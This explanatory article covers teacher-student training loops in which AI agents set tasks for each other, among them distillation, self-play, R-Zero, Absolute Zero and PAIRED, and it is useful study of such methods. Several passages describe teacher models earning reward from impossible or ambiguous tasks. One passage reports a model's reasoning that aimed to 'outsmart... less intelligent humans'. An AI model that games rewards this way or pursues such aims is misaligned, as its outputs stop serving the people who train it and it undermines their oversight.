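# Teacher-student training loops among AI agents

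## What a teacher-student loop is

In a teacher-student training loop, one AI agent, the teacher, produces something that changes a second agent, the student, and the result shapes what the teacher produces next. The teacher may produce a set of exercises, a correction, advice or a whole training run. Most current examples pair language models, and most date from 2025 and 2026, though the idea is older.

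Researchers build such loops largely because human teaching material is expensive. A language model that already does well at mathematics needs hard problems with reliable answers, and people write those slowly. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more speculative reason, which is that a system that has surpassed humans may have little left to learn from tasks they set. If a model can write its own exercises and a reliable checker can mark them, the supply has no obvious limit. The student may still stop improving, and much of the literature deals with loops in which it did.

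### One round, step by step

A round is one pass through the loop. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop in which the teacher sets programming puzzles. A teacher that sets tasks is usually called a proposer (some papers say challenger), and the student that attempts them is usually called a solver.

The proposer writes a short Python program and chooses an input for it. Say the program reverses a word and the input is "lamp". A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, "pmal", as the right answer. The puzzle must then pass the data gate, the rule that decides which of the teacher's products the student may train on. Here the gate admits a puzzle only if the program runs without error and gives the same output on two separate runs. The solver then sees the program and the input, but not the output, and makes sixteen attempts to predict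 the output. In the plainest version, each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and a training algorithm adjusts the solver's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes) to make the rewarded answers more likely.

So far this is ordinary training on machine-made exercises. It becomes a loop when the solver's results are used to train the proposer. For each new puzzle, Pu and colleagues have the solver make eight fresh attempts and compute the share that are right. This share, called the pass rate, is central to the subject. The proposer's reward is one minus the pass rate, so it gets 0.25 for a puzzle the solver gets right six times out of eight, and 0.75 for one the solver gets right only twice. The training algorithm then makes the proposer more likely to produce the higher-reward kind of puzzle in the next round. As the solver improves, the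 rewards for earlier puzzles fall, and the proposer shifts towards harder ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a system that trains search agents in this way, relies on the same pressure to move its proposer from simple questions to ones that need several steps of searching.

The teacher and student can train together or in turns. Pu and colleagues update both at every step, while *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one at a time. Its challenger first learns to write difficult questions for a frozen solver, then writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver trains on those that pass a filter while the challenger stays frozen. In *Sherpa* (2026), the lesson is a conversation rather than a task. The teacher drafts a solution to a problem, discusses the problem with a student whose needs it must infer from the replies, and is rewarded for the student's improvement, as measured by a final test.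 A teacher can also change a student without training its weights, by rewriting the instructions or notes the student reads before starting work.

The pass rate is an unreliable measure of the student's progress because it also depends on how hard the teacher's current tasks are. It can fall while the student improves if the tasks get harder, or rise without any improvement if they get easier. To find out whether the student has improved, researchers need a held-out test of questions that neither agent trained on or earned rewards for.

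### Distillation and self-play, the older relatives

The words "teacher" and "student" came into common use in machine learning through knowledge distillation, a way of transferring what a large network has learned to a small one. The classic account is *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, but Hinton and colleagues train the small network to reproduce all the large network's probabilities, which they call soft targets.

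Many of these probabilities are too close to zero to have any influence on training, so the method first flattens them. If the network's raw score for label *i* is *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising *T* spreads the probability more evenly, and the small differences among wrong labels become large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 when it is put to use.

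On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected a single number in the network that made it answer "3" too rarely. They picked the correction that gave the best test score, so the figure is somewhat inflated, but the soft targets for other digits had still taught the student a good deal about what a 3 looks like.

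This is effective teaching, but it is not a loop, because the large network finished training before the small one began and the student's 74 errors did not change the teacher. Repeating the process with ten more students would not make it a loop. Later variants, in which the student writes and the teacher corrects, come closer. A teacher that keeps improving is not enough to make a loop either. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), the teacher trains by competing against a frozen copy of itself to write better chains of reasoning, while the student trains against the frozen copy's output. Both models are updated in every iteration, but the teacher's updates do not depend on how the student is doing, so the teaching is still one-way under the definition used here. *Teach-to-Reason* presents this independence as a gain in efficiency, since neither model has to wait for the other.

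Self-play has the feedback that distillation lacks. A program that plays against itself faces an opponent that improves at the same rate, and this method produced strong players of checkers from 1959, backgammon in the 1990s and Go in 2016. But both players are only trying to win, and neither sets tasks for the other.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave the two sides different jobs. Two controllers, Alice and Bob, take turns running one body. In one version, set in a small maze with a key, a door and a light switch, Alice moves about and changes things, then stops. Bob takes over and must either undo what Alice did or, after the maze resets, repeat it. Alice earns more the longer Bob takes and less the longer Alice took, so Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Bob attempts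 real tasks, such as reaching a flag, alone and needs fewer practice runs because the maze is already familiar.

One of their smaller experiments tests how much it helps for Alice to adapt. In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at the very start but then held Bob back, because Bob never got to practise long journeys. An Alice that learned from Bob's results kept lengthening the journeys, so feedback to the teacher mattered in this toy setting. By the end, though, this approach had only matched a much simpler technique that rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar places.

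### Who fills the roles

Besides a teacher and a student, a loop needs a way to grade answers and a data gate, which controls what enters the training set. When a program such as a code interpreter or proof checker can determine whether an answer is right, that program is the verifier. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so a judge, which is a language model, scores them instead. The teacher, student, verifier, judge and data gate are roles, and the number of separate models that fill them varies a good deal.

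Zhao and colleagues use a single model as both teacher and student. It writes a task in response to one prompt and an answer in response to another, and because the two roles share weights, training either one changes both. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, whose weights then diverge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge from a different model family. Its challenger and solver are copies of a Qwen model, while its judge is built on Llama.

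| Loop | Teacher and student | What marks the answers | What the gate admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One model, two prompts | Python interpreter | Tasks whose programs run without error |
| Pu and colleagues | One model, two prompts | Python interpreter, or agreement among the student's own answers | Programs that run and give the same output twice; in some experiments, everything readable |
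| Huang and colleagues | Two copies of one model | Majority vote among the student's answers | Questions on which 3 to 7 of 10 answers match the majority |
| Chu and colleagues | Two copies of one model | A separate judge, which also trains | Tasks on which the judge's scores vary most |

The figures in the third column may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues have no verifier, so they treat the solver's most frequent answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. If six of ten answers agree, the system records a pass rate of 60%, whether or not the six are right. The pass rate therefore measures agreement, which only sometimes indicates that an answer is correct.

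Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits how much the student, or solver, can learn. Once the solver has mastered every distinction the judge can make, the judge's scores give it no further information. They therefore train the judge too, using pairs of answers where they can infer which is better from how each was produced. For example, the solver's answer to a task should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering.

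A model that can solve hard problems is not necessarily a good teacher. Developers commonly train a model to solve such problems and then use its written reasoning to teach weaker models. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) points out that this training rewards correct solutions but not explanations that another model could learn from.

### How the student changes

Nearly all changes to a student's weights in these loops come from two training methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, is training by imitation. The student receives questions with finished answers, usually including the reasoning, and the algorithm raises the probability that the student would write those answers word for word. This requires something that can already write good answers, which in a teacher-student loop can be the teacher.

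Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to grade answers. The student writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. The hard part is deciding how much to adjust for each answer. A correct answer is worth reinforcing if the student nearly always gets the question wrong, but it provides no new information if the student always gets it right. The size and direction of the adjustment are usually called the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected.

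Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the first, to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which most of the loops described here use. It samples a group of answers to the same question and lets the group's average serve as the expectation. For an answer with reward *r*ᵢ,

advantage = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

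Suppose the student answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the first answer much more likely and the other three somewhat less likely. With two right answers out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. With three, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. *MASPO* (2026) gives the general rule that if *x* of *n* answers are right, each right one gets √((*n*−*x*)/*x*) and each wrong one gets −√(*x*/(*n*−*x*)).

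Now suppose all four answers are right. Every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Four wrong answers also make every advantage zero. In both cases, the computation used to answer the question teaches the student nothing. All that remains in the GRPO formula is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which can at most pull the student back toward that version. The problem is not specific to GRPO, because if everything the student might write earns the same reward, no change in what it writes can earn more. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because a worked solution gives the student something to imitate even if it never solves the question itself.

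In practice the border between useful and useless tasks is blurred, because a small group can be unanimous by luck. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability. For a task with pass rate *p* and a group of *G* answers, it is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With eight answers and a pass rate of 50%, the answers all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. This happens 43% of the time at a pass rate of 90%, and 66% of the time at 5%. Sampling more answers makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, which lowers the figure for a 5% pass rate to about 4%. "Never solved" therefore means never solved in a given number of attempts, and a task that seems hopeless in one experiment may be usable in another that samples more answers.

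A fixed set of questions becomes less useful for the same reason. *DAPO* (2025) reports that as training continues, the model gets more questions right in every sampled answer, so less of each batch teaches it anything. *DAPO* draws extra questions and discards those whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong until the batch is full, and the model then reached the same performance sooner. Discarding questions cannot create new ones at the right level, but a teacher that tracks the pass rate and writes new tasks can, at least in principle. This is the main technical argument for closing the loop.

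It also means that one number the system generates about itself can end up steering both agents and the gate between them. Any such loop raises three questions. The first is what each agent is rewarded for, since a proposer that gains from the solver's failures can gain as much from an unanswerable puzzle as from a hard one. The second is what may enter training, because a student that practises on a faulty answer key learns its errors. The third is how to test the student with questions from outside the loop, because without such a test, a student that has improved will look much like one that has only learned to agree with itself.

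## Teaching by setting tasks

*R-Zero* tests how far a language model can improve at mathematics without outside questions or answers. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle, released it in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Several later systems build on it or retrain it as a baseline, as *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) does.

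### R-Zero, a loop without an answer key

The challenger and the solver both start as copies of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further as an assistant. The challenger is told to act as an expert setter of competition problems, to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give a final answer. R-Zero uses the solver's majority vote instead of that answer.

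A round begins with the challenger's training, which lasts five updates while the solver stays frozen. For each new question the solver writes ten answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label. If *p* is the share of the ten that match it, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repetition. Suppose the challenger asks how many ways there are to tile a certain floor, and six of the ten answers are 42. Then *p* is 0.6, which is 0.1 away from one half, and the reward before the penalty is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Five matching answers would have earned the full 1, and ten would have earned nothing.

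Without the penalty, the challenger could find one question with a high reward and repeat it. R-Zero therefore compares all the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that comes from machine translation, and groups similar ones. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a tiling question that resembles no other loses 1/128, or less than 0.01. If it belongs to a group of 32 similar questions, it loses 0.25, and its reward drops from 0.8 to 0.55. The total reward cannot go below zero, and a question in the wrong format gets zero automatically.

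The challenger then writes its 8,000 candidate questions. The tiling question passes the data gate because six of its ten answers match, and the gate accepts three to seven. The solver trains for 15 updates on the questions that pass, writing five new answers to each. For the tiling question, an answer of 42 earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

If the correct answer is 40, and the other four attempts found it, this training makes the solver more likely to answer 42 and less likely to answer 40. The next round starts from the updated solver.

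Huang and colleagues justify aiming for one half with a result from earlier work, which implies that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 1/2. But *p* is the chance of earning the reward, and here the solver earns it by agreeing with the vote. A question may split the vote because it is at the right level of difficulty, or because it is ambiguous. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, makes a related objection. Its student has to learn to use tools, and a reward based only on the solver's confusion does not measure whether a problem would improve its use of them.

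The gate has a similar weakness. It removes questions with very little agreement, partly because these are often badly posed, but it also removes those with eight or more matching answers, where the majority is most likely to be right. The solver therefore practises on questions with moderate agreement, for which the answer key may be wrong.

### Gains, then a decline

Huang and colleagues tried R-Zero on two sizes of Qwen3 and two of OctoThinker, a family derived from Meta's Llama models. All four models improved their average score across seven mathematics tests. The table compares the main results after three rounds with a control in which the solver practised on questions from an untrained challenger. The last column gives results for the Absolute Zero system, which Huang and colleagues ran on the same models.

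| Starting model | Before training | Untrained challenger | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

In their published abstract, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.49 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion weights. This is the figure usually quoted, but the main results table shows a larger gain of 7.36 points, from 42.57 to 49.93, and the seven individual scores average to those figures. In an experiment that removed parts of the system, the full version is listed at 49.07, which is consistent with the gain in the abstract. The differences are small and don't affect the conclusion that the model improved.

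The gain outside mathematics is less clear. The abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning, but the detailed results show the average rising from 26.34 to 31.15, a gain of 4.81. The paper also lists the untrained model's score on one of the three tests in that average as 50.58 in one place and 37.38 in another.

The improvement on the mathematics tests was uneven. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 38.2 to 52.9 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but fell from 10.3 to 9.6 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard American school competition. Still, training on self-made questions worked almost as well as training on human-labelled problems. When Huang and colleagues trained the same model on the labelled problems instead, it averaged about 50.6 across the seven tests. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than using the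 labelled problems alone, so the self-made questions helped even when labelled problems were available.

The control used an untrained challenger to test how much of the gain depended on training it. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 2.4 points, about a third of its full gain, and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.5 of its 5.1 points. Training the challenger helped in all four cases, but most of the larger Qwen model's gain came from just having questions to practise on.

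The results by round are less encouraging. The next table shows them for Qwen3-4B-Base over four rounds, once with separate models setting and solving the questions and once with a single model doing both. "Labels correct" is the share of pseudo-labels that agreed with answers from Google's Gemini model.

| After round | Two models: score | Two models: labels correct | Shared model: score | Shared model: labels correct |
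|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

With two models, the first round raised the student's score by about 5.5 points, the next two together added about one point, and the fourth lowered it by 2.6. The student still scored higher than before training, but lower than after the first round. A smaller model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size that Huang and colleagues tracked eventually did. *Dr. Zero* had a milder version of this problem, with little or no improvement after the second iteration.

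R-Zero's main results all come from the end of the third round, when the four-billion-parameter model performs best. Anyone using the method on a new subject would need a held-out test to know when to stop, and that test would require some of the outside answers that R-Zero was meant to do without.

The most obvious possible cause is errors in the answer key. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. They found that 79% of the pseudo-labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Gemini's figures are lower in every round, and by the third the gap is 14 points. Both checks show a steep fall, but the exact level is uncertain because GPT-4o and Gemini both make mistakes in mathematics and the checks used different samples.

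Part of the reason is that the challenger's questions got harder, as intended. The solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, judged against GPT-4o's answers, but only 47% of the third round's. As the questions got harder, the solver's majority vote was correct less often.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels explain the whole decline. The 0.6-billion-weight model started to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were still right, while the four-billion-weight model kept improving until only 48.8% were right. They suggest that training a model only on its own text may also reduce its variety or amplify its biases. Their evidence rules out a single accuracy threshold for models of every size, but wrong labels could still be the main cause in each model, because a larger model may tolerate more of them.

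The shared model did worse from the start and never improved after its first round. By the third round, only about a third of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because a model tends to agree with itself about questions it wrote. Using a separate copy of the model for each role seems to have given some protection.

### Absolute Zero, where an interpreter supplies the answer

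Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero Reasoner avoids the vote by using only tasks whose answers a Python interpreter can compute. It came out in May 2025, three months before R-Zero. Its tasks involve programs, inputs and outputs, and the solver has to supply a different one of these in each of the three task types.

Suppose a program sorts the letters of a word. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input "lamp" and must predict the output, "almp". In an abduction task, it sees the program and "almp" and must find an input that produces it. Because "palm" works as well as "lamp", the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and checks only the output. In an induction task, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. The interpreter tests that program on examples the solver has not seen, which makes it harder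 to pass by listing the visible ones.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. Each time, the proposer sees a few earlier tasks and has to write a different one. The gate checks that a program runs and gives the same output twice, and it also rejects programs that use certain risky software packages. The proposer's reward is again one minus the pass rate, except that a task the solver never gets right earns zero, so the proposer isn't rewarded for setting impossible tasks.

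A single model both proposes and solves three types of task, so it learns from six kinds of attempt at once, and some kinds may earn far higher rewards than others. The training algorithm compares each reward only with others of the same kind, so that a good deduction task isn't rated poorly just because an easy abduction answer earns more.

Absolute Zero trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though every practice task was about code. Rival models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

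Zhao and colleagues emphasise that Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 is 1.8 points above that of the best comparable system trained on human-curated problems. The comparison is less clear because the two systems started from different models, and the choice of starting model mattered about as much as the source of the exercises. The rival system, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 57,000 curated problems and reached 48.6. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from that same model. Among systems that started from the programming version, Absolute Zero scored 50.4 and the best of the others scored 44.3.

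Larger models gained more. Among the programming models, the one with 3 billion weights improved by 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion by 10.2 and the one with 14 billion by 13.2. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 updates. Llama3.1-8B, a weaker starting point, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when another system trained it on human-curated problems.

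This looks more stable than R-Zero, whose solver declined after only 60 updates. Absolute Zero also used one shared model without the early decline that Huang and colleagues saw with theirs. This may be because an interpreter computes the answers, so an overconfident model can't corrupt them. But the two systems differ in their starting models, tasks and training algorithms, so comparing them can't show that the interpreter caused the difference.

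Training the proposer mattered less than one might expect. The general-purpose seven-billion-weight model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when it was trained only on the solver's attempts, though this still changed the proposer somewhat because the two roles shared weights. Removing the examples of earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8, and training on deduction tasks alone lowered it to 43.3. In this system, the range of tasks seems to have mattered more than how well the proposer had learned to judge their difficulty.

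Correct answers alone do not make one task-setter better than another. When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same four models, R-Zero had the higher mathematics average each time, despite its faulty labels. However, its students had practised mathematics, while Absolute Zero's had practised predicting what programs do. Results on general reasoning were more mixed. Absolute Zero did better with OctoThinker-3B (16.0 to 11.1), and R-Zero did better with OctoThinker-8B (23.0 to 18.4). Absolute Zero's interpreter guarantees correct answers but restricts the teacher to questions that can be answered by running code.

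Zhao and colleagues also report a few disturbing passages in the written reasoning of their Llama-based model. One includes the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need human oversight. A few scattered examples cannot show whether the training caused these passages.

### A teacher and a student that start from nothing

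R-Zero and Absolute Zero start with models already trained on enormous amounts of human writing. "Zero data" in their titles means that nobody supplied the exercises. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more strictly. Its teacher and student are two small networks that start with random weights, and neither trains on human-made data.

The teacher, called the generator, writes short programs in a simple language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a memory cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, so its output begins 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The student, called the learner, sees only the output and tries to predict each byte (a number from 0 to 255) from those before it. The correct answer is always the byte the program actually outputs next. Every string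 of instructions runs, because the language ignores unmatched brackets and cuts off programs that go on too long, so there are no invalid tasks to filter out.

The difficulty lies in finding sequences that are worth learning. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that just by printing random bytes. They chose a reward based on what the learner has been able to learn so far. For each program they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the learner's weights would have to move to predict that program's output better. They then compare it with the direction in which the weights have actually moved since the halfway point of training so far (at round 1,000, since round 500). In simplified form,

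reward = |gradient · recent change in the weights|

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The full version also scales each weight's entry by the size of step the training algorithm would take for it. A sequence the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero and earns little. Random bytes produce a large gradient, but it should point in directions unrelated to the learner's progress, so they also earn little. The highest rewards should go to sequences that extend what the learner has begun to pick up.

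In each round, the learner trains on 1,024 new programs, altered copies of successful old ones, and a selection from earlier rounds. By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs at random from the same language and found none that produce these sequences, which implies that random search would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of them.

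The researchers tested the learner on text, images, sound, music, computer code and DNA to see whether the exercises had taught it anything more widely useful. Scores are in bits per byte. A model that treats all 256 byte values as equally likely scores 8, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Learners with one million weights scored 5.34 on English web text, 4.16 on C code and 2.20 on melodies when trained through the loop, compared with 7.75, 7.92 and 7.09 when trained on random programs. The loop-trained learner still predicted English poorly, but it had never seen any English before the test.

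Prediction also improved steadily with more computation. Cowsik and colleagues fit the curve

*L* = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the error in bits per byte, *C* is the amount of computation, *E* is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and *A* and *α* are constants. For text, *α* is 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models that train directly on text run from 0.048 to 0.099. This doesn't make self-made sequences a better teacher of English than English itself. The exponent describes how fast the error approaches the floor, and the floor is higher for a student that has never met an English word. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about the world have to come from the world.

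Students trained on a hand-designed alternative, sequences from randomly generated grammars, learned more about text and code. These sequences have the nested structure of sentences and programs. The loop's students did better on images, music and speech, and were better at working out a rule from examples. After enough examples, they could reverse strings with almost no errors, and they learned to add two numbers without any change to their weights.

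The practical benefit so far is that models need less real data to finish training. A model with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million bytes of real audio after going through the loop, compared with 496 million when starting from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. Much of the difference in quality had disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the compute used by the loop itself, on the grounds that many later training runs could benefit from it.

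Only the generator sets tasks, and it is not rewarded for complexity itself, although UA.News' *Researchers develop method for training AI without human data*, which relays a report in the *Jerusalem Post*, describes two models creating increasingly complex tasks for each other. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine of Tel Aviv University, who supervised the study, calls it a proof of concept with small models. No model in the study had more than 25 million weights. The term "zero data" needs a small qualification, because the researchers used scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to train the weights.

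Cowsik and colleagues also tested the teacher separately from the student it had trained alongside. They collected programs from different stages of the generator's training and used each collection to train a new student from scratch. Collections that included later programs produced better students, so the generator had become a better teacher in general, not just for its original student.

Feedback from the student explains only part of this success. As a control, Cowsik and colleagues kept the generator but shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that a program's reward no longer depended on its own value to the student. The error on text rose from 5.34 to 5.96, still far below the 7.75 of random programs. About three-quarters of the advantage on text therefore remained without a meaningful reward, perhaps because the generator went on reusing and altering old programs.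 When they instead reversed the reward's sign, so that the generator was rewarded most for the least useful programs, the error reached 10.62, worse than treating every byte as equally likely.

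## What the teacher is rewarded for

A teacher trained by reinforcement learning produces more of whatever has earned it a high reward, whether or not that helps the student. Cowsik and colleagues made their reversed reward bad on purpose, as a test, but commonly used rewards have subtler faults. Researchers would like to reward a teacher for how much the student learns from its tasks, but this is slow to measure, so most use a quicker measure, such as how often the student fails.

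### Difficulty, extreme and moderate

The simplest such reward is the share of attempts that fail,

1 − *p*

where *p* is the student's pass rate. Pu and colleagues' proposer earns this, and it is highest for a task the student can never do. Their data gate removes programs that crash, but a program that scrambles a long number thousands of times runs perfectly well, and a language model has almost no hope of predicting its output. The proposer could earn the full reward for such a program while the student learned nothing.

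Zhao and colleagues deal with this by giving the proposer zero when every attempt fails. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, gave a comparison teacher the same rule, with 32 attempts at each question. If the student's true chance of success is *p*, the teacher's average reward under this rule is

1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)^32

because (1 − *p*)^32 is the chance that all 32 attempts fail. A question the student gets right 1% of the time earns 0.27 on average, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.50. The peak is 0.87, at a pass rate of about 11%. With only eight attempts, the peak would move to 26%. The rule therefore still favours questions that the student usually gets wrong, which is reasonable if the answer key is reliable. If the teacher writes the key, a question with a wrong answer that the student happens to give one time in nine earns as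 much as a hard question with a right one.

Other loops reward moderate difficulty, for example with

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds and highest when it succeeds half the time. R-Zero's reward has the same peak but falls away in straight lines. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe another variant in a system called SPICE, whose teacher writes questions about documents. It uses a bell-shaped curve centred on a variance of 0.25, which is the variance of right-or-wrong marks when half the answers are right.

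These rewards exclude impossible tasks but favour ambiguous ones. Suppose the teacher asks how many squares are on a chessboard. Some of the student's answers will be 64, and others will be 204, which includes the larger squares. If the answers split evenly, the teacher receives close to the maximum reward. Training may eventually push the student towards one reading, which will lower the reward, but the student will have learned a convention rather than any mathematics.

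One response is to keep the reward and change the teacher's input. Yu and colleagues kept R-Zero's formula but showed the challenger up to five human-written examples before it wrote a question. They drew the examples from a small sample of a public collection of 232,000 questions. With a 5% sample, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 across nine tests, compared with 53.7 for ordinary R-Zero. The solver also trained on the human questions, so the gain can't all be attributed to better teaching. The paper also describes a term that measures how closely a new question resembles the human ones, but neither the printed reward formula nor the algorithm includes it.

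### Showing that a task is possible

A more direct way to avoid impossible tasks is to have another agent do them first. In the Alice-and-Bob scheme, Alice sets a task by carrying it out. Sukhbaatar and colleagues define the rewards in terms of time:

Bob's reward = −*γt*_B

Alice's reward = *γ* max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A)

Here *t*_A and *t*_B are the times Alice and Bob take, and *γ* is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as those for real tasks. If Bob fails, *t*_B is the time left in the episode when Alice stopped.

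Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and *γ* is 1. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob then fails, his time counts as the remaining 90 steps and Alice earns 80. If Alice takes 30 steps and Bob fails, his time counts as 70 and Alice earns 40. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob completes the task in 12, Alice earns 2. So Alice does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, under ideal conditions, if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, Bob must know the quickest route between any two states. Alice can't be earning anything at that point, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was taking longer than necessary and could improve. Nor can Bob be slow at a task that Alice never sets, because Alice could then earn a reward by setting it. The argument assumes a finite number of states and actions with predictable effects, and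 it doesn't show that training will reach this point. Another group had argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that instability would require a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour relative to Alice's, which they think unlikely in practice.

The scheme also needs a world that can be reset or in which actions can be undone, and the teacher can only set tasks within that world. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, removed the second restriction by letting the teacher build the world itself. Their system, PAIRED, has a teacher that places the walls, the start and the goal of a maze. Two students then try to solve it. The one the researchers want to train is called the protagonist, and the other is the antagonist. The teacher's reward is the regret,

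regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If the maze has no route to the goal, both students score zero and the teacher earns nothing. The teacher earns a reward only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, which shows that a better performance was possible. If quicker solutions score higher, the teacher also has a reason to keep mazes simple. For example, if the protagonist fails two mazes and the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one, the teacher earns more from the short maze.

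Regret, a term from decision theory, measures how much worse a choice turned out than the best available one. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two strategies and two possible worlds. Strategy A scores 0 in both worlds, while strategy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A cautious rule based only on the worst outcome favours A, because 0 is better than −1. But A could miss out on 100 points and B on only 1, so a rule that minimises the largest regret favours B. A teacher that only tries to lower the student's score corresponds to the cautious rule, and is rewarded for building unsolvable mazes.

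The experiments support this. Dennis and colleagues trained protagonists with PAIRED, with a teacher rewarded for the student's low scores, or with randomly placed walls. They tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, using five training runs per method and ten trials for each. On a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those whose teacher tried to lower their scores and 0% for those trained on random walls. On the hardest maze, the PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in 0%.

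A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with a teacher that pushed on its joints. After the researchers removed an initial limit on the strength of the pushes, the teacher that was rewarded for low scores drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the PAIRED teacher kept the task solvable.

### What each reward favours

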